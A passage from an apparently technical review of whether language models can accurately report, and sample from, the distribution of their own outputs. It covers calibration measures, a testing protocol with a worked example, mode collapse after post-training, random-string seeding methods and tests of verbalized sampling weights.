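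Pooled calibration is a weak test, because a model can pass it without any information about its outputs. If a list covers all $k$ possible answers and gives each a weight of $1/k$, the average output frequency of the listed answers is also $1/k$, because the frequencies add up to 1. Suppose a model always outputs mango but gives mango and four other fruits a weight of 0.2 each. The five frequencies are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.2, so pooled calibration is perfect even though the total variation distance (TV) between the weights and the frequencies is 0.8.

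Averaging can also make a weak relationship look strong. In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) had four models label each answer "certain" or "uncertain" and compared the labels with the answers' token probabilities. On a set of search-engine questions, the correlation across individual questions was between 0.22 and 0.37. Sorting the questions into ten bins and comparing the bin averages raised it to between 0.75 and 0.95.

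In most fields only the pooled test is practical, because the grouping loss is hard to estimate without several labels for the same case, as Perez-Lebel and colleagues note. Rerunning a prompt provides those labels, so a test of self-reports should aim for per-prompt agreement. A pooled plot can still reveal a consistent bias, such as weights that are always too low for the most common answer.

### A protocol

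1. Fix the conditions the report refers to. Record the exact prompt, the model version, the temperature and other sampling settings, and whether the model reasons before it answers. "Default settings" is too vague. Of the three models that Del and colleagues tested, one has a recommended temperature of 1.0 and the others 0.6.

2. Ask for output frequencies under those conditions, with "anything else" as one of the options. Decide whether the model may reason before it reports, since this can change what the report measures. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, found that the stated confidence of one DeepSeek model barely separated right answers from wrong ones when it could not reason (an AUROC of 56%). A few hundred tokens of reasoning raised this to 80%. A second model that saw only the reasoning could reconstruct very similar confidence levels, so the numbers may simply summarize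 the alternatives that came up in the text. A self-report that follows long reasoning could likewise be a count of a few trial answers.

3. Collect the outputs in fresh conversations that never contain the report. Two hundred runs are enough for a prompt with a handful of common answers.

4. Group equivalent wordings by a rule chosen before counting, and apply the same rule to the answers in the report. Nakkiran and colleagues mostly used pattern matching for mathematics and a second language model for other answers. It is worth checking a sample by hand. When a person checked 200 automatic grades for Ghosh and colleagues, five were wrong, all of them correct mathematical answers that the grader had rejected over formatting. Merging categories can lower TV but never raise it, so a very generous rule flatters the report. Refusals and unreadable replies need a decision too. Arabi and colleagues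 leave unreadable replies out of the frequencies and give their rate separately, which suits a test of sampling from a target. In a self-report they are outputs like any other and should have their own category.

5. Turn each list into a distribution. If the weights add up to less than 1, the missing probability can go to "anything else", or the tester can rescale the list. The coffee list adds up to 0.47. Leaving the latte joke at 0.15 treats the list as a forecast of all replies, and rescaling it to 0.32 treats the list as a forecast for only those replies that contain a listed joke. Lists that add up to more than 1 have to be rescaled or rejected, and the tester should say how many there were. It helps to prevent the problem in the prompt. When Wang and colleagues dropped the instruction that probabilities must add up to 1, GPT-4.1's Brier score for correctness on multiple-choice questions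 rose from 0.163 to 0.236, and rescaling the numbers afterwards brought it back to 0.159. Removing the "none of the above" option on open-ended questions hurt Qwen3-4B badly, with a rise from 0.333 to 0.476.

6. Repeat the report, perhaps 20 times, and vary its wording. Ghosh and colleagues measured confidence with a number from 0 to 100, with five verbal labels, and with a choice between answering and passing. The correlations between these formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. Most of the numbers were 90 or higher, but on 27% of those questions the models passed when a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one cost 2 and a pass scored 0. Under that scoring, passing makes sense only below a confidence of two thirds.

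7. Subtract the TV that sampling noise alone would produce. With 100 runs, the measured frequency of a 50/50 output is typically off by 4 percentage points, so even a perfect report has an average TV of about 0.04. For a report with several weights, the expected noise is roughly $\tfrac12\sum_a\sqrt{2w(a)(1-w(a))/(\pi n)}$, where $n$ is the number of runs and $\pi$ is here the usual 3.14. The tester can also simulate many sets of $n$ draws from the stated weights and average their TV. The measured TV minus this figure is the *excess TV*.

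8. Compare the report with simple alternatives. One gives equal weights to the same list of answers. Another is a second model's guess about the first model's outputs, which shows whether the self-report contains anything an outsider could not have worked out.

Excess TV averages zero for a perfect report but understates large errors, because noise inflates the measured difference only when the true difference is small. If a model states 0.5 for an answer whose frequency is 0.8, the measured TV over 100 runs averages 0.30, and subtracting 0.04 for noise leaves 0.26. The Brier divergence with its finite-sample correction is right on average for errors of any size, so both measures are worth reporting.

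### A worked example

In this invented example, a tester sends a model the prompt "Name a musical instrument. Reply with one word." in 200 fresh conversations, at temperature 1 and without reasoning. The tester also asks the model 20 times how often it would give each answer, and asks another model 20 times to predict the first model's replies.

The frequencies need confidence intervals. The textbook formula, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, breaks down when there are few runs or the frequency is near 0 or 1. For a model that says mango eight times out of eight, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends either a Bayesian interval or the *Wilson interval*, which for the mango runs goes from 68% to 100%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also settles on Wilson for yes-or-no data. With measured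 frequency $\hat q$, $n$ runs and $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat q+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat q(1-\hat q)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The results are:

| Answer | Runs | Output frequency | 95% interval | Self-report (average) | Other model's guess (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piano | 116 | 0.58 | 0.51–0.65 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Violin | 44 | 0.22 | 0.17–0.28 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
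| Guitar | 24 | 0.12 | 0.08–0.17 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Cello | 10 | 0.05 | 0.03–0.09 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Anything else | 6 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The self-report is about right for violin and cello, too low for piano, and too high for guitar and unlisted instruments. These intervals cover only the noise in the runs, but the report is noisy too. If the piano weight has a standard deviation of 0.08 across the 20 lists, its average has a standard error of 0.018. Combining this with the frequency's standard error of 0.035 gives an interval of 0.10 to 0.26 for the piano gap, which is estimated at 0.18.

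The scores for the whole distribution are:

| Report | TV | Excess TV | Corrected Brier divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.200 |
| Self-report | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.051 |
| Other model's guess | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.025 |

For the self-report, the squared differences add up to 0.0546. The correction for 200 runs removes 0.0030. Averaging only 20 lists also adds error, equal to the combined variance of the five weights (0.0154) divided by 20, or 0.0008. Subtracting that too leaves 0.051. A 95% interval that allows for both kinds of noise runs from about 0.02 to 0.09, so the report is clearly not accurate.

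The model's own weights score much better than equal weights, but equal weights are easy to beat here because they use the model's own list of instruments. The other model did better than both. Its lead of 0.026 is only slightly larger than the margin of error of about 0.02, but there is no sign that the first model has special access to its own frequencies. It may have relied on the same general knowledge as the other model, such as which instruments people tend to think of first.

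A user who asks only once gets a single list instead of the average of 20. The expected divergence of a single list is the divergence of the average plus the variance between lists, or 0.051 + 0.015 = 0.066. Frequencies measured from $m$ plain requests have an expected Brier divergence of $(1-\sum_a q_a^2)/m$, which here is about $0.60/m$. That equals 0.066 when $m$ is about 9, so a single list is about as accurate as frequencies measured from nine plain requests. Averaging more lists could raise that number to at most about 12, because averaging doesn't remove the error that all the lists share.

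Results from one prompt are weak evidence about a model in general, so a full test would repeat these steps on many prompts and average the corrected divergences. The confidence interval for that average should come from resampling whole prompts, because a model may predict itself well on prompts about instruments and badly on ones about fruit, and more runs of the instrument prompts would not reveal that.

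## Tests in which the prompt states the distribution

In many experiments, researchers state a target distribution in the prompt, such as 70% A and 30% B, rather than leaving it open as in "Name a musical instrument". They ask the model for a single draw, repeat the request in fresh conversations, and compare the output frequencies with the target. Some also ask the model to describe the target.

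### Coins, marbles and dice

Renda, Hopkins and Carbin found in 2023 that open models asked for random numbers produced distributions far from uniform. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, examined next-token probabilities. One of their prompts describes a bag with 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, and the model fills in the color of the marble someone draws. GPT-4o gave red a probability of 99.7%, when about 50% would be right. GPT-4o mini often chose the first color in the prompt and Llama 3.1 8B the second, whatever the numbers were.

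Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model to flip a coin and roll a die. In ten tries each, both models always answered heads and 4. Specifying a *fair* coin in half of the tries made almost no difference, and GPT-4.1 still gave heads a probability of 0.999. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models on a range of statistical distributions. When each answer came from a separate request, 10 of the 11 failed on every distribution. When the target was a set of heights with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the models' answers had standard deviations of about 1 to 6 cm.

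The prompts in all these studies described a target distribution, or implied one by mentioning a coin or a die, and none included a question about how often the model itself would say "heads".

### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

The most detailed comparison of the two abilities is *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, by Jang, Kim and Lee. Most of its tests use GPT-4o. When told to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, the model chose A in all 200 calls. When asked for the distribution instead, in a single call, it correctly gave 0.70 and 0.30.

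The model's answers depend on the instruction. When the researchers swapped the probabilities, the model chose B all 200 times. When they asked for 1 or 5 with equal probability and never 2, 3 or 4, it always answered 1. It seems to treat a distribution as an instruction to give one particular answer.

Jang and colleagues then tried ten prompts on five targets: a fair coin, the 70/30 choice, a uniform choice from 1 to 5, and two uneven distributions over five options. Eight prompts asked for one draw per call, and the last two asked for a description:

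| What the prompt does | Mean TV from the target |
|---|---|
| Asks for one draw | 0.52 |
| Also reports the model's measured output frequencies | 0.47 |
| Apologizes for unclear instructions and restates the target | 0.48 |
| Reports the measured frequencies as those of "the assistant" | 0.50 |
| Warns about mode collapse | 0.52 |
| Shows 20 example draws | 0.50 |
| Asks the model to follow four steps silently | 0.43 |
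| Gives a sampling algorithm to work through in writing | 0.48 |
| Asks for a list of 20 draws | 0.03 |
| Asks for the probabilities | 0.03 |

A model that always gave the likeliest answer, or one of the answers tied for likeliest, would have a mean TV of 0.54 on these targets. The plain request had a mean TV of 0.52, which is close to complete collapse. The error for stated probabilities is about as low as it could be. The test used ordinary software to draw 200 samples from them and compared those samples with the target, so even perfect probabilities would have had a mean TV of about 0.04.

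Describing these targets is easy, though. The numbers are already in the prompt, so the model may only need to copy them.

The list of 20 draws was also a kind of description. If the model were sampling, the order would vary from list to list, but it was almost the same each time. For the fair coin, the lists mostly alternated between heads and tails. Asking for a list of one draw brought the problem back, with a TV of at least 0.30 on each of the four targets in that test. With five draws per list, TV was 0.20 or lower on all four. The model apparently needs a long enough list to produce the right proportions.

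### Why temperature and reasoning don't help

The collapse is already present in the scores the model gives to possible tokens, before any random draw takes place. Under the softmax rule, if the top two tokens have scores that differ by $g$, the ratio of their probabilities at temperature $T$ is $e^{g/T}$. A 70/30 split requires

$$\frac{g}{T}=\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3}\approx 0.85.$$

For the 70/30 prompt, Jang and colleagues measured a gap of 14.75 between the log-probabilities of A and B, so the temperature would have to be about 17 to produce a 70/30 split. OpenAI allows a maximum of 2, at which B would appear about once in 1,600 calls. The gap was only 6.5 when the prompt left out the probabilities, so telling the model to choose B 30% of the time made B nearly 4,000 times less likely at temperature 1.

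Working through a sampling algorithm fails for a different reason. The model had to think of a random number between 0 and 1 and answer A if it was below 0.7. Across 200 calls, its numbers ranged from 0.23 to 0.65, so the correct answer was always A. On two of the five-option targets, the model's answer matched the number it had just written in only 37.5% and 20% of calls.

GPT-4o is generally bad at picking random numbers. Asked for a whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model avoided it and returned 37 in 52% of calls. Asked for a whole number from 1 to 10, it returned 7 in 97% of calls.

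The wording of the prompt can also matter a lot. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that several models gave nearly even coin tosses in one language and collapsed in another. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked a model to choose randomly from left, right, up, down and fire. The model favored "up", but when they reordered the list, it favored "left" and "right".

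### Results from newer models

Jang and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment on five other models. The means below are averages of their results for the five targets:

| Model | Mean TV, one draw per call | Favorite number from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 73 (11% of calls) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.35 | 42 (91%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.39 | 1 (33%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.47 | 47 (100%) |
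| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 53 (89%) |
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 42 (78%) |

GPT-5.4 is clearly better than GPT-4o but still a poor sampler. When asked for lists of 20 draws, the five other models had a TV of at most 0.05 on every target.

Gu and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, show how the problem could cause harm. Their prompt tells a model to guard four computer servers by inspecting one per request, each with equal probability, so that an attacker can't exploit a pattern. In 1,024 independent calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C 70.0% of the time, B 29.7%, A 0.2% and D 0.1%. An attacker who noticed this and attacked D would succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% against a guard who chose each server with equal probability. Gemini 3.5 Flash did equally badly. The prompts and target distributions here are about as simple as they could be, and the models can work out that equal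 probabilities are best.

GPT-5.4 does less well on a broader test. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) has 448 problems based on 40 kinds of distribution. Some name the distribution, while others describe a random process and the model has to work out the distribution itself. In one problem, the model is given each of six components' chance of failing an inspection and has to say how many fail. The model answers each problem 100 times, and the test compares its answers with 10,000 draws from the true distribution.

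The comparison uses the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic*, which is the largest difference between the two sets in the share of answers at or below any given number. A model fails a problem only if a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. With these sample sizes, the gap has to exceed about 0.22, so the test is lenient. Even so, the best model, Nemotron 3 Super, passed only 33% of the problems. GPT-4o passed 24%, GPT-5.4 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 5%. A conventional random number generator passed them all.

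These scores come from models with reasoning turned off. On the text and code problems, turning it on raised the pass rate by 1 percentage point for Nemotron and 3.5 for DeepSeek V3.2. Asking for ten draws per call helped much more, raising Nemotron's pass rate from about 35% to 52%.

A failure on *UnpredictaBench* can mean the model misunderstood the distribution, so the benchmark doesn't isolate sampling as well as the 70/30 test does. This may partly explain why the benchmark ranks GPT-4o above GPT-5.4, while Jang and colleagues found the reverse. Neither paper covers the most recent frontier models, which may do better. The sampling instructions in both papers concern the target distribution.

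### How post-training makes sampling worse

*Post-training* turns a base model into a chat model by teaching it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Jang and colleagues compared three small base models with their instruction-tuned versions on the five targets. Mean TV rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B, and from 0.20 to 0.54, the score of a completely collapsed model, for Qwen2.5 7B.

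The developers of OLMo-2, an open model family, have released a version from each stage of training, so the researchers could see where the error grew:

| OLMo-2 7B after | Mean TV from the target |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 0.236 |
| Learning to imitate good answers | 0.321 |
| Learning to favor preferred answers over rejected ones | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 0.442 |

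Each stage builds on the one before, so the table can't show how much damage a stage would do alone. But additional training doesn't always do damage. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions more tokens, many of them code, had a TV of 0.168, slightly better than the base model's.

The researchers showed the base models three worked examples that the tuned models did not see, because base models don't follow bare instructions reliably. This may have made the task easier for the base models, so a second experiment used the same prompt throughout. The researchers took the change that tuning had made to the model's parameters and added varying amounts of it to the base model. For Qwen2.5, TV rose from 0.198 with none of the change to 0.459 with all of it, and to 0.519 with 125% of it.

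Gu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in token probabilities. When they asked Qwen3 8B for a random digit, the base version gave every digit a probability between 5% and 14%, while the post-trained version gave one digit 66% and another 31%.

On balance, the pass rates in *UnpredictaBench* also suggest that instruction tuning makes sampling worse. Abaskohi and colleagues write that tuning slightly improved the pass rates of three small models, but the pass rates they list elsewhere for the tuned models don't support this. The base version of Qwen3.5 2B passed 16.6% of the text and code problems, while the tuned version passed 14.4% of the code problems and 12.6% of the text problems. The base version of Llama 3.2 1B passed 11.3%, while the tuned version passed 10% of the code problems and 4.2% of the text problems. The difference for the third model is too small to show which version is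 better.

Training that rewards each answer separately favors always giving the best one, which works for factual questions but fails for a coin toss. This doesn't explain why base models also miss their targets by about 0.2. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) offer one possible reason in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, where they show that the more even a next-token distribution is, the harder it is to learn accurately. A model needs more capacity to store such a distribution and more training steps to fit it.

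The collapse may be reversible. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that further training on examples from a target population brought the variety of four models' answers closer to the right level.

### A test on real opinions

A model can't produce a good description by copying the numbers if the prompt leaves them out. Jang and colleagues tested this with 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of American adults, each with answers on a five-point scale. They compared two ways of using GPT-4o to estimate how the public had answered.

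The usual way to predict survey results with a language model is to simulate respondents. Each call describes a person by race, sex, age, education, income and party, and asks for that person's answer. Pooling 100 such answers per question gave an average TV of 0.46 from the real results. Asking the model once per question for the share of the population choosing each answer reduced the average TV to 0.22.

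Simulated people may do badly because their traits differ from those of the real respondents. To check this, the researchers gave the simulated people the traits of actual respondents to each question. The total variation distance was 0.48, no better than before.

The simulated people were also too predictable. The researchers ran each of 100 combinations of person and question 50 times, and for 57 combinations the answer never changed. People who share six traits still disagree with each other, so repeated calls with the same description should produce varied answers, even though any one person might always answer the same way. Varying the question's wording and the order of the options made the answers more varied and lowered the TV to 0.36.

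Even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, its descriptions had a lower TV than the simulated people (0.34 compared with 0.49). This suggests that the advantage of descriptions is not limited to questions whose results the model knows well. Pew publishes its results, so the model may have seen some of them in training, and its descriptions could be less accurate for populations that nobody has surveyed. The description prompt asked about the public, and the other prompt asked for one person's answer, but neither asked GPT-4o to predict its own answers.

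### Giving the model something random to work with

Models can sample well if the prompt supplies the randomness. Gu and colleagues put a random number in the prompt, such as 0.6394, and asked for a uniform choice from seven colors. Qwen3 32B divided the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts and picked the fifth color, purple, because 0.6394 lies between 4/7 and 5/7. With a new number in each call, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters chose digits in proportions statistically indistinguishable from uniform. Those with at least 8 billion could also draw from a normal distribution, which requires harder arithmetic. The bias came back when the models had to invent their own *seed*, the starting number for a random number algorithm.

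Letting the model run code does not always solve the problem. In the same study, Gemini models wrote programs that called a standard random number function without setting a seed. The system that ran the programs appears to have started from the same state each time, so the results were deterministic. Telling the models to set the seed from the clock fixed this for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 sometimes left out the line that set the seed.

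*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) describes a method that needs no code or outside number. The prompt tells the model to write a random string of characters and then use it to choose an answer. Models often add up the characters' numerical codes, divide the sum and take the remainder. For the string "K7mP", the codes 75, 55, 109 and 80 add up to 319, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 10. If remainders 0 to 2 mean heads and the rest mean tails, heads has a probability of about 0.3, and this string gives tails.

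A long string works better than a single number because small amounts of randomness accumulate. Suppose each character's code is odd 70% of the time, independently of the others. The sum of $n$ codes is then even with probability

$$\frac{1+(1-2\times0.7)^n}{2}.$$

For one character this is 0.3, and for ten it is 0.50005. The bias almost disappears, although every character is still biased.

The table shows results for a coin with a 30% chance of heads, and for nine options of which one has a 36% chance and the others 8% each. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which, like TV, is 0 for identical distributions:

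| Model | Coin, plain prompt | Coin, string prompt | Nine options, plain prompt | Nine options, string prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.117 | 0.010 | 0.290 | 0.034 |
| o4-mini-high | 0.086 | 0.013 | 0.062 | 0.019 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.138 | 0.018 |

A conventional random number generator scored 0.002 and 0.014 with the same number of draws, so DeepSeek-R1 came close to the best possible result. GPT-4o scored 0.117 for the plain coin because it answered tails every time in all ten sets of 100 calls. This independently confirms the collapse that Jang and colleagues found.

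Misaki and Akiba note that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often get the arithmetic wrong. The method can also fail if a model uses only the first character of its string, or writes nearly the same string each time. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) report in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* that Qwen3.5 27B repeatedly started its "random" strings with "K7mP9xQ2". They also asked six newer models for random strings, and all six clearly favored some characters. Kimi K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 available characters.

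A model can sample from a stated distribution by writing two strings and comparing them position by position. At each position, it writes 1 if the first string's character has the higher character code and 0 otherwise. Both strings have the same bias, so neither is more likely to have the higher character. If two characters match with probability $c$, the chance of a 1 is $(1-c)/2$, close to one half when matches are rare. Sixteen such digits make a binary fraction between 0 and 1, which the model can convert into a draw from the stated distribution.

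Guo and colleagues compared this method with a plain request and with a single string, using five models and five continuous distributions. This method had the lowest Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic in 24 of the 25 cases. For Claude Opus 4.6 and a normal distribution, the statistic was 0.65 with a plain request, 0.48 with one string and 0.17 with two. Even 0.17 is above 0.096, the level a perfect sampler would exceed only 5% of the time. Qwen3.5 27B stayed below that level on all five distributions.

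In all these studies of seeds and strings, the prompt instructs the model to sample from a target distribution. The method changes the model's output frequencies, but nobody asked the models to report those frequencies.

### Why an accurate description can be a poor self-report

GPT-4o described the 70/30 target correctly and then chose A every time. If its 0.70 and 0.30 had been a self-report, the TV from its output frequencies would have been 0.30, and the Brier divergence 0.18. The other targets lead to the same conclusion, because TV obeys the triangle inequality:

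$$\mathrm{TV}(\text{description},\text{outputs})\ \ge\ \mathrm{TV}(\text{target},\text{outputs})-\mathrm{TV}(\text{description},\text{target}).$$

The averages from the five targets give a right-hand side of 0.52 − 0.03 = 0.49. An accurate description of the target must describe collapsed outputs badly.

On the survey questions, Jang and colleagues measured the total variation distance between a model's description of public opinion and the pooled answers of the people it simulated. The distance was 0.51 for Qwen3 8B and 0.56 for Qwen2.5 7B, both small open models.

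These results don't show that the models lack knowledge of their own behavior. The prompts asked about a target or a population, and 70/30 was the right answer to the question GPT-4o received. The same is true of the prompts in which Arabi and colleagues had a model name a distribution and its parameters. If asked how often it would choose A in 200 fresh conversations, GPT-4o might have said "always" or repeated 70%, and the experiments are compatible with either answer.

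The prompt most closely tied to the model's own behavior included its measured output frequencies, followed by a request for a draw from the target. Mean TV fell only from 0.52 to 0.47. A model can therefore have accurate information about its outputs and still be unable to correct them, so bad sampling is not evidence of bad self-knowledge.

Good sampling isn't evidence of self-knowledge either. When DeepSeek-R1 uses a random string, its coin tosses match the target distribution about as well as a random number generator's. It could then report its own probabilities accurately just by repeating the ones in the prompt.

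A test of self-knowledge therefore needs prompts on which the model's output frequencies differ from the target, and collapsed models have many of these. On the 70/30 prompt, a model that always chooses A is off by 0.30 if it reports the target as its own frequency, and exactly right if it predicts its collapse. The tester would still have to compare that prediction with another model's guess, because anyone who has read about mode collapse could guess that a chat model will always choose A.

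## Tests of the weights models attach to lists of candidate outputs

GPT-4o could describe a 70/30 target by copying the numbers from the prompt. A request for five coffee jokes with probabilities doesn't include the probabilities, so the model has to produce them itself. The best-known method that uses such lists is verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference.

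Their standard prompt asks for five responses, sampled at random either from the full distribution or from its tails, where each response should have a probability below 0.10. In most of the experiments, the prompt defines the number beside each response as the estimated probability of "this response given the input prompt (relative to the full distribution)". Taken literally, that number is the model's estimate of how likely it is to give the response, so the list would be a self-report.

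A weight of 0.15 beside a story can only describe a type of story, because the probability of the exact text is far too small. Even if a model gave every token of a 200-token story a probability of 0.8, that exact story would have a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. The prompt gives no rule for sorting stories into types. One-word answers don't have this problem, so the most informative tests use lists of states or airports.

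### Typicality bias

Zhang and colleagues also offer an explanation for mode collapse. Chat models learn partly from people's choices between two replies, and people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read. The paper calls this *typicality bias*. It measures how typical a reply $y$ is by its probability under the base model, $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$, and writes the reward that training learns from people as

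$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\ln\pi_{\text{base}}(y),$$

leaving out a term that is the same for every reply to a prompt. Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how useful the reply really is and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias.

Training then looks for the output probabilities with the highest average reward, minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the base model. The solution is a standard result:

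$$\pi(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\ =\ \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

If several replies are equally useful, they differ only in the first factor. Any bias makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, which has the same effect on complete replies as lowering the temperature. For example, if the base model gives three equally good answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $\gamma$ is 3, the trained model gives them 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05.

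To check that the bias exists, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies rated equally correct from a public dataset. The more typical reply tended to be rated more helpful, and a difference of one standard deviation in typicality raised the odds of this by 42% to 47%, depending on the base model. In four other datasets, raters preferred the more typical reply 54% to 62% of the time, though the rater in one of them was GPT-4 rather than people. Some of this preference may be reasonable, because equally correct replies can still differ in clarity.

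The bias is probably not the only cause of mode collapse. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from successive versions of one 70-billion-parameter model. The base model scored 45.4%. With a direct prompt, which simply asks for one poem, the version trained to imitate good answers scored 20.8%, and the version later trained on preferences scored 10.8%. About 70% of the loss in variety therefore came before any training on preference data.

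Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, look for the problem in the next-token probabilities instead. In the 14 models they studied, a few valid tokens have most of the probability, and the other valid tokens are scattered among invalid ones in a long tail. Raising the temperature therefore shifts much of the probability from the top tokens to invalid ones. If sharpening were the only problem, a higher temperature would undo it, at least for one-token answers. The collapse persists in recent models. For example, GPT-5.5 repeatedly named Valparaíso in Chile when asked for a random city.

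### What a request for a distribution could recover

Zhang and colleagues argue that what a model collapses to depends on the prompt. Suppose a model has collapsed completely, so that it always gives the same reply to the same prompt. If asked for a joke, it always tells the most typical one. If asked for a list of jokes, it always gives the same list, and picking from that list at random gives each joke an equal chance. If asked for a list of jokes with probabilities, it also gives one fixed list, but picking jokes according to those probabilities can reproduce any distribution, including the one the base model learned in pretraining.

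The paper's proof shows only that this is possible. It assumes that the list contains every possible answer and that each weight equals the answer's probability under the base model. If the weights are off, the resulting probabilities are off by no more than the largest error in the weights. Experiments are needed to show whether real weights are close to the base model's probabilities.

If the weights from verbalized sampling match the base distribution, they must be wrong as a self-report. In the example with $\gamma=3$, a model that recovered the base distribution perfectly would give weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while its output frequencies were 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05, a total variation distance of 0.28. The better verbalized sampling reverses mode collapse, the less accurately its weights describe the model's output frequencies under direct prompting.

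The poem experiment supports the weaker claim that verbalized sampling recovers variety. The method kept the diversity score at about 30% through the later stages of training, roughly two thirds of the base model's level. However, that score counted all the poems in each list equally, regardless of their weights.

### Weights for the fifty states

The main test of the numbers themselves uses the request "Name a US state". Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet for all possible answers with probabilities, and averaged the weights over ten trials. They compared these averages with how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a collection of about 900 million web documents. They also collected 500 direct replies, and made the same comparison for plain lists of states without probabilities. The table gives the KL divergence (the logarithmic divergence) from the corpus frequencies:

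| Source of the distribution | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Direct replies | 14.89 | 16.16 |
| Plain lists, which amount to equal weights | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| Stated weights, average of ten lists | 0.132 | 0.122 |

The very large values for direct replies are hard to interpret because they must depend on the small number substituted for zero when a state never appeared. The comparison with equal weights is more useful. Divergence was about 70% lower with the stated weights than with equal weights, so the stated weights contain information about how often people write about each state.

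The weights are less precise than a divergence of 0.12 may suggest. With natural logarithms, that value is compatible with a total variation distance of up to about 0.25. Averaging ten lists also improves accuracy, so a user who asks only once will probably get less accurate weights.

This test compares the weights with corpus frequency, so it does not measure whether they agree with the model's own outputs. Corpus frequency also differs slightly from the distribution in the theory, which is how the base model would answer the question. People often mention states without having been asked to name one, and a search for "Washington" also finds the president and the capital. The paper's comparisons for countries and programming languages, which *Hearsay or Fact?* describes, have the same limits.

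The results imply that the weights are inaccurate as self-reports of how often the model gives each answer. Direct replies to this question cluster on a few states, such as California and Texas, while the weights follow the corpus across all fifty, so the two distributions must be far apart. Zhang and colleagues collected the data needed to calculate that distance, but they compared each distribution with the corpus instead.

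### Weights and choices for 300 airports

Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, come closest to a direct comparison. Their prompt describes a traveler leaving from Indianapolis and lists 300 American airports. In one version, Llama 3.3 70B gives the traveler's preferences as probabilities. In the other, it names one destination, and the researchers repeated this 300 times in independent calls:

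| | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Airports named in 300 single choices | 1 | 2 |
| Share of choices for Chicago O'Hare | 100% | 97% |
| Airports in about 20 weighted lists | 35 | 34 |
| Share of the weight on the top five airports | 58% | 46% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence between weights and choices | 0.64 | 0.61 |

The maximum divergence here is 1. When one distribution puts all its weight on O'Hare, a divergence of 0.64 means that the other gives O'Hare a weight of about 0.18. The model therefore gave about 18% to a destination it chose every time, which would be a very bad self-report. The TV was about 0.82.

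But the prompt asked for a traveler's preferences, not a self-report, and Huang and colleagues treat the weights as the model's beliefs about the possible destinations. Read that way, 18% for O'Hare may be more realistic than 100%, but the study has no data on real travelers to check this. In tasks where human data exist, *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that stated distributions tend to be more accurate than the pooled answers of simulated people, as in the opinion surveys.

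Larger and smaller versions of the same model also assigned different weights. Across 20 descriptions of travelers, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B gave the highest weight to the same airport only 30% of the time. Differing weights can both be accurate as estimates of how often each model gives each answer, but not as probabilities for the same travelers.

This test covered one model and one departure city, and the prompt supplied the possible answers. No published study appears to compare the weights in a list with the frequencies of direct replies when the model has to think of the answers itself, as it does for jokes or stories.

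### Separating the list from the numbers

Zhang and colleagues also tested plain lists, which makes it possible to see how much of the benefit comes from asking for several answers and how much from asking for probabilities:

| Measure | Direct prompt | Plain list | List with probabilities |
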